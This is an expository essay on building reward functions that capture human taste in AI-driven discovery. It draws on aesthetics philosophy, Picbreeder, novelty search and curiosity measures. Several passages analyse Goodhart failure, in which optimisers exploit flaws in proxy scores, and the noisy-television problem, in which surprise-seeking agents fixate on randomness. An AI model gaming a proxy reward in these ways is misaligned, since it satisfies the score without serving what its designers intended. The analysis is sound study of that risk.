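# Encoding Human Taste and Preferences in Reward Functions for AI-Driven Discovery

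## Search, reward and human judgement

AI-driven discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to search for things that nobody has yet made or found, such as images, theorems, chess puzzles and research ideas. A program can produce far more candidates than anyone could look through, so it needs a rule, called a reward function, that gives each candidate a score. The search or training process then works to raise that score. Some rules are easy to write, such as one that checks whether a proof is valid. But people also want a theorem to be interesting, an image to be beautiful, a puzzle to be surprising, and the result to be roughly what they had in mind. There is no agreed rule for these qualities, so any reward function for them is a stand-in for human judgement. The central question is how well the stand-in still matches that judgement once a powerful search optimises it.

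### Generate, evaluate, keep

The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton, who won a Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error, describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing different options, testing them, and keeping and building on the ones that work. He sees the same loop in biological evolution and the scientific method. Image and language models produce variation easily, but Sutton objects that without evaluation, a good new idea is lost because its value goes unrecognised.

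AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics and programming, uses a language model to propose changes to a piece of code and an evaluator to score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that users typically provide the evaluator. The system stores high-scoring programs and uses them as starting points for later changes. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that the system optimises whatever the scoring code measures. Writing that code takes a lot of work even when the problem is purely mathematical. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and reward landscapes that would lead it to valid solutions.

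And those problems had computable tests. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that the method covers only domains that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code. Even in those domains, a test of correctness does not measure how interesting a result is, since a proof checker passes dull theorems as well as deep ones. A Fields Institute lecture abstract, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, argues against finding proofs first and picking out the interesting ones afterwards, because a program that cannot tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove.

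When no test of correctness exists, a person can usually still judge the results, but may not be able to explain how. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a phrase from the American judge Potter Stewart, "I know it when I see it". Its example is interestingness, the quality that makes a find worth attention or further work. A person who recognises interestingness on sight can run the search loop, but only by being present to judge what it produces.

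### Rewards and proxies

A measurable quantity that takes the place of the value people care about is a proxy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets the two side by side. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $\hat{R}$ the proxy, and let $\pi$ be the policy, meaning the generator's probabilities of producing each possible output. Then $J(\pi)$ is the average of $R$ over what the generator produces, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is the average of $\hat{R}$, and the proxy gap is

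$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

A gap between the proxy reward $\hat{R}$ and the true reward $R$ may do no damage. If $\hat{R} = R + c$ for some nonzero constant $c$, every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all candidates exactly as the true reward would, so choosing by it works equally well. An error matters when it changes the ranking, especially when it raises the rank of candidates that the search can reach.

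*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) applies the same separation to the common complaint that automated research systems lack taste. No one can compute true quality, so the system optimises an evaluator's score instead. "Generative taste" is the rate at which the system proposes novel lines of work before it has seen any score. "Evaluative taste" is the gap between the evaluator's score and true quality. The two need different remedies, because a better generator does not fix an evaluator that gives high scores to the wrong things, and may make matters worse by supplying more of them.

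### Filtering, steering and training

A score can enter the loop at different points, and it has more influence over the outcome at some of them than at others.

The mildest use is filtering. The generator finishes $n$ candidates, the program scores them, and the highest scorer survives, a procedure called best-of-n. The generator itself never changes, so every winner is something it could have produced unaided. The number $n$ sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how hard the process selects for the score. Researchers often express this pressure as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it is at most

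$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which comes to about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 4.5 for 256. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this bound to compare different scoring models fairly, since all of them face the same pressure at a given $n$.

The slow growth of the logarithm is a little misleading. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a flaw that earns it the top score. The chance that the pool contains such a candidate rises from about 1 percent with ten candidates to 63 percent with a thousand, and whenever the pool contains one, a flawed candidate is selected.

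In steering, the program uses the score during the search. High-scoring candidates become the parents or starting points of the next ones, as in AlphaEvolve, and they usually go into an archive, the stored collection of finds from which the search continues. If the program misjudges a candidate and discards it early, it also loses all of that candidate's possible descendants.

Training goes further than other uses of the score because it changes the generator itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. In the textbook version, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$. The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

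It takes a small trick to fit image generation into that scheme. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each of these steps as an action. The state is the text prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the half-cleaned image $x_t$; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero until the end, when the finished image $x_0$ receives its score $r(x_0, c)$. The simplest form of the method then changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

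$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

The algorithm generates a batch of images, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that the steps that produced high-scoring images become more probable, in proportion to the score. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

The formula does not depend on what $r$ measures. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as one reward and the output of an aesthetics predictor, a simple model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images, as another. The training procedure is identical for both, so any difference in the value of the resulting pictures must come from the reward.

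Repeated training can make common what the original model would almost never have produced. To restrain it, developers often add a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of its starting model $\pi_0$. The training process then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_0),$$

and a smaller $\beta$ means a looser leash. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) accordingly defines optimisation pressure in training as the reciprocal of the penalty's weight.

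Goodhart failure is the loss of agreement between a proxy and the intended value when the proxy is optimised. Wahi shows that distance from the starting model doesn't measure this risk, because a small move may reach a flaw in the proxy while a large one may lead to regions where the proxy is accurate. Goodhart failure has no single threshold because it depends as much on where the proxy's errors lie as on how strongly the proxy is optimised.

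### Search without a goal

All of this assumes that someone has a target, even if only a vague one. Open-ended search has no fixed goal. Its purpose is to keep producing things that an observer finds new and worthwhile. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) defines a process as open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. By this test alone, endless random noise could count as open-ended if the observer considered every frame different.

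Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a condition that excludes noise. Their observer watches a sequence of artifacts and keeps a predictive model of it. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The sequence is novel if less predictable things always lie further ahead:

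$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system produces output that is both novel and learnable. A television showing static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and after that nothing gets less predictable. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels is not open-ended either. Each switch is a surprise, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering would find them new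 and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of the field might find nothing new.

Interestingness does not appear in these formulas. Hughes and colleagues locate it in the observer's choice of $\ell$, since the error measure determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting. This shows clearly where taste enters but leaves the taste itself unspecified. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that rearranges silverware in slightly new configurations, a task they consider learnable but dull. An observer who cares about the exact position of silverware might still have plenty to learn from that robot.

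### Picbreeder

The best-known search of this kind guided by people ran on Picbreeder, a website that opened on 1 August 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), who developed the site at the University of Central Florida, describe how it worked in *Picbreeder*. A user picked one or more appealing images from a set of 15, and the program mutated and crossed them to make 15 new ones. The user repeated this until an image seemed worth publishing. This technique is called interactive evolution. The site set no goal, and the user served as an unusual reward function, because the user gave choices instead of numbers and could change preferences between generations.

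A compositional pattern-producing network generates each image. It is a small network of functions, such as sines and Gaussians, that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the colour at that point. Mutation changes connection strengths and adds functions and connections, so images can become more intricate over generations.

To test how much of the result was due to human selection, Secretan and colleagues evolved networks of the same type for similar numbers of generations but picked the parents at random. The images had structure but resembled nothing familiar, whereas human selection had produced faces, fish, birds and landscapes.

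People tire, though. The usual estimate, which Secretan and colleagues take from earlier work, is that one person lasts 10 to 20 generations, often too few to reach anything notable. Pooling votes does little to solve this. The Living Image Project, an earlier site where visitors voted on which images should breed, got through 25 generations in 14 months. Picbreeder instead let anyone take a published image and continue its evolution in a direction of their own, while the original stayed unchanged. By August 2010, about 88 percent of the published images descended from another published image. The average image had gone through about 20 generations in its own session and 151 in all, counting its ancestors. Fewer than 2 percent of the 763 images in the top-rated category had taken 20 generations or fewer.

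*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI models in place of the users. It uses a surviving dataset of 9,758 published images and their ancestry, collected until the site closed around 2016. The archive is large for hand-picked work but tiny by computing standards. Branching spread the fatigue over many people without removing it. Users made about 155,000 selections in the site's first three years, whereas a single automated run of the kind described next scores 4.5 million images.

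In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) replaced human selection with a formula. They chose six images that Picbreeder users had evolved and used the same algorithm to evolve each one again, scoring every candidate by its pixel-by-pixel similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation. The algorithm reproduced a simple crescent in 11 of the 20 runs and an eye in only one. It never reproduced the most famous of the six, a skull that users had evolved in 74 generations.

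The reason is that the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Such images score low on likeness to a skull, and they would have scored even lower on a more exact measure.

The comparison was somewhat unequal, since no user had set out to find a skull, and Woolley and Stanley grant that a person trying to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail too. Some methods can reach the target by following a score. Earle and colleagues point to later work in which gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's weights together, matched Picbreeder images well once the network's layout was fixed in advance. But that requires having the skull already, and the users who kept the crescent and the dish did not have it. They kept those images because they liked them, and their liking turned out to be a better guide than a measure of distance to the skull. To replace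 those users, a program needs their liking written down as a score, and the practical question is what that score must include.

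## Aesthetic value and whether a formula can capture it

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff published *Aesthetic Measure*, an attempt to calculate beauty. He described looking at something as a small piece of work. The object's complexity, $C$, is the effort of attention that it demands, and its order, $O$, is the harmony or symmetry that repays the effort. The aesthetic measure is the return:

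$$M = \frac{O}{C}.$$

A score like this would suit an automated search very well, since a program could compute it for millions of candidates without asking anyone.

### Birkhoff's measure

Birkhoff defined order and complexity separately for each narrow class of objects, among them vases, melodies and poems. For polygons, as Douchová explains in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (2015), he set

$$O = V + E + R + HV - F.$$

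The table shows a slightly simplified version of his rules, applied to a six-pointed star standing on one point and a square standing on one side.

| Term | What Birkhoff counted | Possible values | Star | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Mirror symmetry about a vertical line | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $E$ | Visual balance | −1, 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $R$ | Rotational symmetry: half the number of turns that bring the shape back to its starting position, up to a limit of 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
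| $HV$ | Fit with a grid of horizontal and vertical lines | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $F$ | Faults, such as angles under 20 degrees or corners too close together | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ | Number of straight lines that contain all the edges | 3 or more | 6 | 4 |

The star's twelve edges lie along six lines, so its complexity is 6. Its order is also 6, so $M = 6/6 = 1$. The square has the same order but only four lines, so $M = 6/4 = 1.5$. A square standing on a corner loses one point of order for its fit to the grid, which lowers $M$ to $5/4 = 1.25$.

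No polygon has a higher $M$ than the upright square. The order terms add up to at most 7, so a shape on five or more lines can't exceed $7/5$. The best triangle, the equilateral one, reaches $7/6$. Among shapes on four lines, the square scores highest. A program that searched all polygons for the highest $M$ would therefore always return a square. Birkhoff noticed this "theorem" himself, and remarked that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far."

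He never tested the measure rigorously on other people. Psychologists soon did, with mixed and mostly disappointing results. In the largest test that Nadal Roberts (2007) describes in *Complexity and Aesthetic Preference for Diverse Visual Stimuli*, Eysenck and Castle showed polygons to more than 1,100 people in 1970. The correlation between $M$ and the ratings was 0.28 for art students and 0.04 for people without art training. Squared, these correlations mean that $M$ accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the art students' ratings and almost none in the others'.

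Birkhoff's rules did no better with vases. In *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) had 60 people, most of them university students, rate 25 simple vase outlines. The vases' average ratings ranged from 15 to 71 on a scale of 1 to 100, but Birkhoff's rules produced only two different scores for the whole set. The correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.20, too small to distinguish from chance with 25 vases.

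In Birkhoff's defence, Douchová notes that these studies measured what people like, whereas he wanted to describe the object itself, apart from the viewer's personal associations. This is a fair reading of the book, but it leaves little besides Birkhoff's own judgement to check the measure against.

Formulas can do much better when someone fits them to ratings. In 1941 the psychologist Hans Eysenck asked 14 people to rank 64 of Birkhoff's polygons and worked out a weight for each of twelve features. Rotational symmetry got the largest weight, 24, and vertical or horizontal symmetry got 20. According to Nadal Roberts, the formula accounted for over 80 percent of the variation in preference and did about as well with new people and new polygons. Hübner and Ufken's own equation, built from the width of each vase and the curvature of its outline, explained 96 percent of the variation in average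 ratings. That figure calls for some caution because the equation has eight fitted coefficients besides its constant and there were only 25 vases. The experimenters had also made the vases by varying just width and curvature, so the equation would be of little help with a vase that has handles.

Eysenck's weights also contradicted Birkhoff by showing that people liked complexity. His simplified formula was $M = O \times C$, with symmetry as the order and the number of sides as a large part of the complexity. Friedenberg and Bertamini (2015), in *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape*, likewise found that people preferred eight-sided figures with longer outlines. Eysenck's formula describes people's preferences among ordinary polygons far better than Birkhoff's does, but it is an even worse target for a search because adding sides to a regular polygon always raises the score. A polygon with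 a thousand sides outscores one with a hundred, though both look like circles, and no polygon scores highest.

Outside such narrow families, complexity does not consistently predict beauty. In *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*, Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) asked 94 students to rate the beauty of 120 images, abstract and representational, some by known artists and some not. Of the four resulting groups, complexity affected ratings only for representational images that were not art. Nadal and colleagues suspect that complexity covers several things (the number and variety of elements, how they are organized, and asymmetry), each with its own effect on beauty. Other theorists have restated order and complexity in terms of information, which leads to the idea of beauty as compressibility. All of these theories still assume that some combination of measurable features can capture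 aesthetic value.

### Sibley's argument

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argues that nobody can get from plain descriptions of a work of art to aesthetic ones by following a rule. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is delicate, balanced or lifeless takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a set of preferences.

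1. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A vase is delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and it nearly always makes sense to ask for an explanation of this sort.
2. A rule-governed concept is one for which some set of features would settle the matter. "Square" has a fixed set. "Intelligent" has a loose and open-ended one, in which skill at chess counts only in favour, and enough such skills together leave no room for denial. A valid contract needs offer and acceptance, and then exists unless something like fraud defeats it.
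3. The features typical of an aesthetic quality never settle the matter in this way. Paleness, slimness and gentle curves go with delicacy, but they go equally well with being insipid or anaemic.
4. Ruling out the opposite features does not help. An object can have every typical mark of grace, and no angularity anywhere, and still not be graceful.
5. Greater precision does not help either. The very shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil another, because the quality depends on the whole combination, and a slight change may make all the difference.

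So a person could accept any non-aesthetic description of a vase, however full, and still reasonably wonder whether the vase is delicate. Sibley insists that a poor vocabulary doesn't cause this difficulty, which would remain even if samples of every shade and curve replaced the words.

Sibley allows some exceptions. A painting made up entirely of very pale bars cannot be garish, so plain features can rule out an aesthetic quality even though they can't establish it. With glassware, thinner may simply mean more delicate. And describing a face as having a wart-covered nose and a greenish pallor may be enough to justify calling it "ugly". *Aesthetic Appraisal*, an article that defends Sibley's conclusion, objects that his talk of negative conditions encourages misunderstanding. But the negative conditions are the useful part for someone writing a reward function. If the user has asked for something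 garish, a program can safely discard the all-pastel candidates, although it can't choose among the rest in the same way.

The premises about typical features and about precision rest on well-chosen examples, but examples of lists that fail do not prove that every list must fail. Sibley's main support is that the question "but is it really graceful?" always seems to remain unanswered, whatever features are listed. That might only show how little people can picture from a description, because nobody can read a million colour values and imagine the painting.

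Sibley's argument is about qualities such as delicacy, while a reward function usually scores how good a work is overall, which he sets aside as a different question. Still, if the overall verdict rests on qualities like balance and vitality, and no rule detects those, then a rule for the verdict would have to reach it without using the reasons people give for it.

### Existence, statement and learning

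Sibley's own starting point invites a reply. If delicacy depends on colours and lines, then two pictures with exactly the same colours and lines ought to be equally delicate. Write $\phi(x)$ for the complete list of an object's non-aesthetic features and $q(x)$ for the aesthetic quality. The dependence is then

$$\phi(x) = \phi(y) \;\Rightarrow\; q(x) = q(y),$$

and whenever this holds there is a function $f$ such that $q(x) = f(\phi(x))$. For digital images the function is easy to picture. An image 512 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 786,432 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The number of possible images is astronomically large but finite, so $f$ is a finite table with "delicate" or "not delicate" written beside each image.

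This leaves Sibley's conclusion standing. He denies that a person can work out the entries from a description, and the table's existence doesn't change that, because someone still has to look at the pictures to fill it in. The disagreement gets confusing because three separate claims are in play:

- A function exists. Something about the object fixes the right answer, whether or not anyone knows how.
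- A rule can be stated. People can write down a procedure that gives the right answer without any exercise of taste, and can understand why it works.
- The function can be learned. From a limited number of judged examples, a program can produce an approximation $\hat{f}$ that is usually right about new cases.

Learning theory makes the last claim precise. If new cases come from a distribution $D$, the requirement is that

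$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{f}(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

for some small error rate $\varepsilon$.

A function can exist without having a short statement or being learnable from examples. A table filled in by coin tosses is a function, but it has no shorter statement, and a million of its entries don't help predict the next one. Taste cannot be that random, since children learn words like "graceful" from examples and apply them to new things, as Sibley himself emphasises. A function can also be learned without being stated. People recognise familiar faces without being able to say how, and the aesthetics predictor that Black and colleagues used as a reward was built from human ratings without any theory of beauty.

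A trained predictor is a stated rule only in the weak sense that every number in it can be inspected. Nobody can read those numbers and see why a picture is delicate. The numbers come from fitting the predictor to the judgments of people who could see the delicacy themselves.

Sibley imagines such a learner, a man with no taste who wants to hide the fact and works out rules by carefully observing examples. The man often says the right thing, but he is guessing rather than seeing, and a small alteration to the object might "unpredictably ruin his calculations." Sibley concludes that the man does not grasp what delicacy is. A reward function doesn't need that grasp if it gets the answers right. But small alterations could also make its answers wrong, and a search works by making small alterations and keeping whatever scores well.

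In the definition of learning, the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies to cases drawn from $D$, but a search does not return a typical case from $D$. As with the one flawed candidate in a thousand, even best-of-n will pick rare misjudged cases if they score highest. A predictor can therefore be accurate on ordinary images and still be unsafe to maximise.

### The same painting in two categories

The function described so far takes only the object as its input. In *Categories of Art*, the philosopher Kendall Walton (1970) gave a famous reason to think this is a mistake. He imagines a society that has no painting but has an art form called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface stands out in relief. Some guernicas roll like hills and others are jagged. If Picasso's own canvas turned up there, people would take it for a perfectly flat guernica.

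Viewers who know *Guernica* as a painting ignore its flatness, since paintings are flat, and respond to its shapes. In the society Walton imagines, every guernica has those shapes, so viewers notice the flatness instead. In a passage reprinted in *Modes of Expression*, a 2020 post on the website Futility Closet, Walton says the work that seems violent and dynamic to one audience would probably strike the other as "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful".

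Walton calls a feature standard for a category if having it helps to place a work there, and variable if works in the category can differ in it. Flatness is standard for paintings but variable for guernicas, and the reverse is true of the colours and shapes. A contra-standard feature, such as a moving part in a painting, tends to disqualify a work from the category. What a work expresses depends on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard, and no one can determine that by examining the canvas alone.

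This limits the earlier claim that a function exists. Two objects that match in every physical detail can merit different judgements if they belong to different categories, so $q(x) = f(\phi(x))$ fails and the function needs another input, the context $c$. Let $u(x,c)$ be the judgement that the object merits in that context. Suppose *Guernica* merits 9 out of 10 for dynamism as a painting and 2 as a guernica. A score $r(x)$ gives only one number, which will be wrong by at least 3.5 in one of the two contexts, and more data about the object can't fix this.

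Training on mixed ratings produces a compromise. If a developer fits $r(x)$ to reduce the average squared error, the best possible result is

$$r^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(x,c) \mid x\right],$$

the average over whatever contexts the ratings came from. With nine raters in ten treating the work as a painting, *Guernica* gets 8.3. A category that is rare in the data then has almost no say in how the program scores its own members. The remedy is to score $r(x, c)$, a step missing from image scorers that ignore the style a user has asked for.

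Adding the category as an input raises the problem of who chooses it. Walton thinks some categories are better than others, and he counts four considerations in a category's favour: the work has many of the features standard for it, the work comes off better when seen in it, the artist meant people to see the work that way, and the category was established in the artist's society. By these criteria, *Guernica* is a painting and the other society is mistaken about it. *Are there correct categories for perception of art?*, a 2014 post on the blog Aesthetics Today, calls this appeal to correct categories a fallacy, but grants that a cubist picture may look confused to someone who takes it for painterly realism. That concession is enough for reward design, because if the judgement changes with the category, the score needs the category as an input even if no category is the correct one.

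It would be a serious error to let the search choose $c$ as well as $x$, because it would maximise over both, and nearly everything scores well in some category. A blank canvas, for example, would score poorly as a landscape but respectably as minimalism. The context has to come from outside the search, for instance from the user's request. This works less well for open-ended search. A Picbreeder image had no artist who planned it and no tradition behind it, and the first cubist paintings were made before cubism was an established category. A reward that scores work only within known categories will undervalue finds that start new ones.

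Walton's society is imaginary, but something similar has happened in art competitions. *Made by and for humans?* (Arielli, 2024) describes a photograph of a flamingo by Miles Astray that took third place in a category for AI-generated images. The organisers withdrew the award when they learned that Astray had used a camera, although the image itself had not changed. However, they were enforcing an entry rule and may have admired the picture as much as before. A closer match is Suzi Dougherty's fashion photograph, which an organiser disqualified because he wrongly thought a machine had made it. He found the mannequins and the shot "too perfect". The same polish might have counted as skill if he had believed that a person took the photograph.

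### Hume and Kant on correct judgement

Adding context to the score doesn't settle what makes $u(x,c)$ the right answer. The two classic accounts come from the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* credits Kant, following Hume, with isolating two conditions that any judgement of taste must meet, subjectivity and universality. Someone who makes such a judgement bases it on a feeling, but claims to be doing more than reporting that feeling. Hume and Kant disagree about what justifies this claim.

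In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume argues that beauty is a matter of sentiment, but that some people are better placed to feel the appropriate one. A true judge has good sense and a delicate perception, has practised on many works, has compared them with one another, and has put prejudice aside. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to show that delicacy is a real ability. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

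Hume gives a reward function a target that a developer can actually measure. Find a set $J$ of qualified judges, collect each judge's verdict $v_j$, and train the score to predict the average:

$$r(x,c) \approx \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} v_j(x,c).$$

It is hard to decide who belongs in $J$. Choosing judges because they like the right works would be circular, so the developer needs a test like the key in the barrel, which reveals fine perception independently of the verdict. Eysenck and Castle found a gap between art students and laypeople, which suggests that the choice of judges matters even for bare geometry. Hume also admits that good judges will differ, without fault, with age, temperament and the customs of their country, so the average may describe nobody's taste.

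Hume's list of qualifications also rules out some data that is easy to collect. Practice and comparison take time, and Sibley's account of critics explains why that time matters. A critic points to a dark mass in one corner, tries a metaphor, and returns to the same line, and the listener begins to see a balance they couldn't see a minute earlier. A click after two seconds records the viewer's reaction before any of this has happened. On Hume's view, the score should predict what a good judge thinks after looking properly.

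Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), makes the claim to agreement much stronger. Someone who calls a wine pleasant speaks only for himself, but someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree. He means that others ought to agree, without predicting that they will. He may make this demand only if his pleasure owes nothing to private interest, such as owning the thing or having a use for it. Kant also holds, as Sibley later did on different grounds, that no rule or proof can force agreement.

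On Kant's model, a reward function would aim at the agreement that people could rightly ask of one another, and no dataset records that. A developer can get closer by discarding ratings that reflect private interest, such as a liking for pictures of one's own town or for a style that one sells. The remaining ratings still record only what people felt, and a large majority for a picture does not establish that everyone ought to find it beautiful. Kant gives the example of a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, although the public and all his friends disagree. Their verdict may give him reason to doubt himself, but he should change his mind only when practice has sharpened his judgement and he can hear the fault himself. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of his readers' verdict would give him reason only to doubt his judgement, not to change it.

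## Novelty, surprise and learning progress as substitutes for interest

Predicting what good judges would think requires data from judges. A search program can instead use its own history and predictive model to measure how different a find is from earlier finds, how badly the program predicted it, or how much the program learned from it. Researchers have used all three measures as substitutes for interestingness.

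We can compare novelty, surprise and learning progress by how each would rank three television screens. One stays black, one shows random static, and one shows a pattern that a viewer can work out after watching for a while. Most people would soon tire of the first two, but would watch the pattern until they had worked it out. A good substitute for interest should rank the screens the same way.

### Distance from earlier finds

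Novelty search rewards a candidate for being different. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define the novelty of a candidate $x$ as its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the current candidates and the archive, and no term in the formula represents a goal. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next ones, and any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.

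Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, each steered by a small neural network that evolution altered. In the comparison runs, a robot's score was its closeness to the goal when time ran out. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot stuck in one of them outscored a robot that had set off on the correct, roundabout route. Evolution by closeness solved this maze in 3 runs out of 40, no better than picking parents at random (4 out of 40). Novelty search, which measured novelty by the distance between robots' finishing positions, solved it in 39.

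Novelty search escapes dead ends because, once a few robots have finished in one, the next robot to finish there has close neighbours and gets a low score. Robots that finish somewhere new are selected to breed, even if they finish further from the goal. Novelty would likewise have been a reason to keep the early ancestors of the Picbreeder skull when they first appeared.

The maze's outer walls limited where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of these walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and evolution that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. A robot that left the maze could always count as novel by stopping on a slightly different patch of empty ground, without learning anything about getting through the maze. Novelty search therefore works best where there are few such trivial differences to find.

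Results can depend heavily on the distance function. Recording each robot's position 200 times along its route instead of once at the end made no significant difference. But describing each robot only by its distance from the goal grouped together robots in opposite corners of the maze, and success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Someone has to decide which differences count, and that decision reflects their taste. Later methods, known as quality-diversity search, also select for how well each candidate performs compared with similar ones.

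Novelty fails the television test if the distance function counts differing pixels. It correctly gives the black screen a score of zero, since each frame is identical to the last. But two random frames of 1,000 black or white pixels differ at about 500 of them, so almost every frame of static is far from everything in an archive of any practical size. Static therefore scores much higher than a pattern that changes gradually.

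### Beauty and interest in bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts from what an observer can do with the data. An observer, human or machine, can store what it sees in compressed form by using the regularities it has already learned. Someone who has seen many faces can store a new one as a typical face plus a few deviations. Let $L_t(D)$ be the number of bits that the observer needs at time $t$ to store the data $D$. The shorter the description, the greater the subjective beauty, and interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows:

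$$B_t(D) = -L_t(D), \qquad I_t(D) = \frac{dB_t(D)}{dt} = -\frac{dL_t(D)}{dt}.$$

(Schmidhuber's own equation has no minus sign, but the text makes it clear that shorter descriptions are the more beautiful ones.) In a program that learns in steps, the reward is the number of bits saved at each step. Here are some illustrative figures for the three screens:

| Screen | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Bits saved |
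|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

Only the pattern is interesting, and only until the observer has worked it out. If that takes ten minutes, interest averages 60 bits a minute, then drops to zero once the description settles at 400 bits. The pattern is then boring, even though it is more beautiful than it was before.

The black screen has the shortest description, so by this measure it is the most beautiful of the three. Schmidhuber avoids that conclusion by comparing beauty only among things the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces. A program told to maximise beauty over all possible images would have no such restriction and return a blank one, much as Birkhoff's formula returns a square. Maximising interest doesn't have this result because the observer has nothing left to learn about a blank image.

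Raw surprise ranks the screens differently. In information theory, an event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, and an ideal code uses the same number of bits to record it. The first two columns of figures are therefore also surprise scores. Before learning, static and pattern tie at 1,000. Afterwards, static still scores 1,000 but the pattern scores only 400, so a program that maximises surprise will end up watching static.

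Birkhoff and later theorists looked for the right balance between order and complexity in the object itself. Schmidhuber thinks no such ideal ratio exists, because the same object can be noise to one observer and a pattern to another. For example, listeners who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than those who haven't. The digits of $\pi$ are an extreme case. A short program generates all of them, but they are noise to a learner that only gathers statistics on which digits follow which, because it will never predict the next digit better than chance.

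No general method finds the shortest description of given data, so a reward function based on this theory has to use a particular learning program. Its score then measures interest relative to that program, and tracks human interest only to the extent that the same things are easy, hard or impossible to learn for both the program and people.

The evidence that the theory describes people consists mostly of examples. While learning to juggle, Schmidhuber noticed in the mirror that he had an "idiotic grin" whenever his juggling improved. The paper ends by proposing an experiment in which people learn sequences and report how much they are enjoying it, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

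### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious program, in 1990, rewarded surprise. The agent's reward was proportional to its predictor's errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something left to learn. Follow-up work in 1991 pointed out that in a world with randomness, such an agent will seek out whatever it can never predict. Researchers now call this the noisy-television problem.

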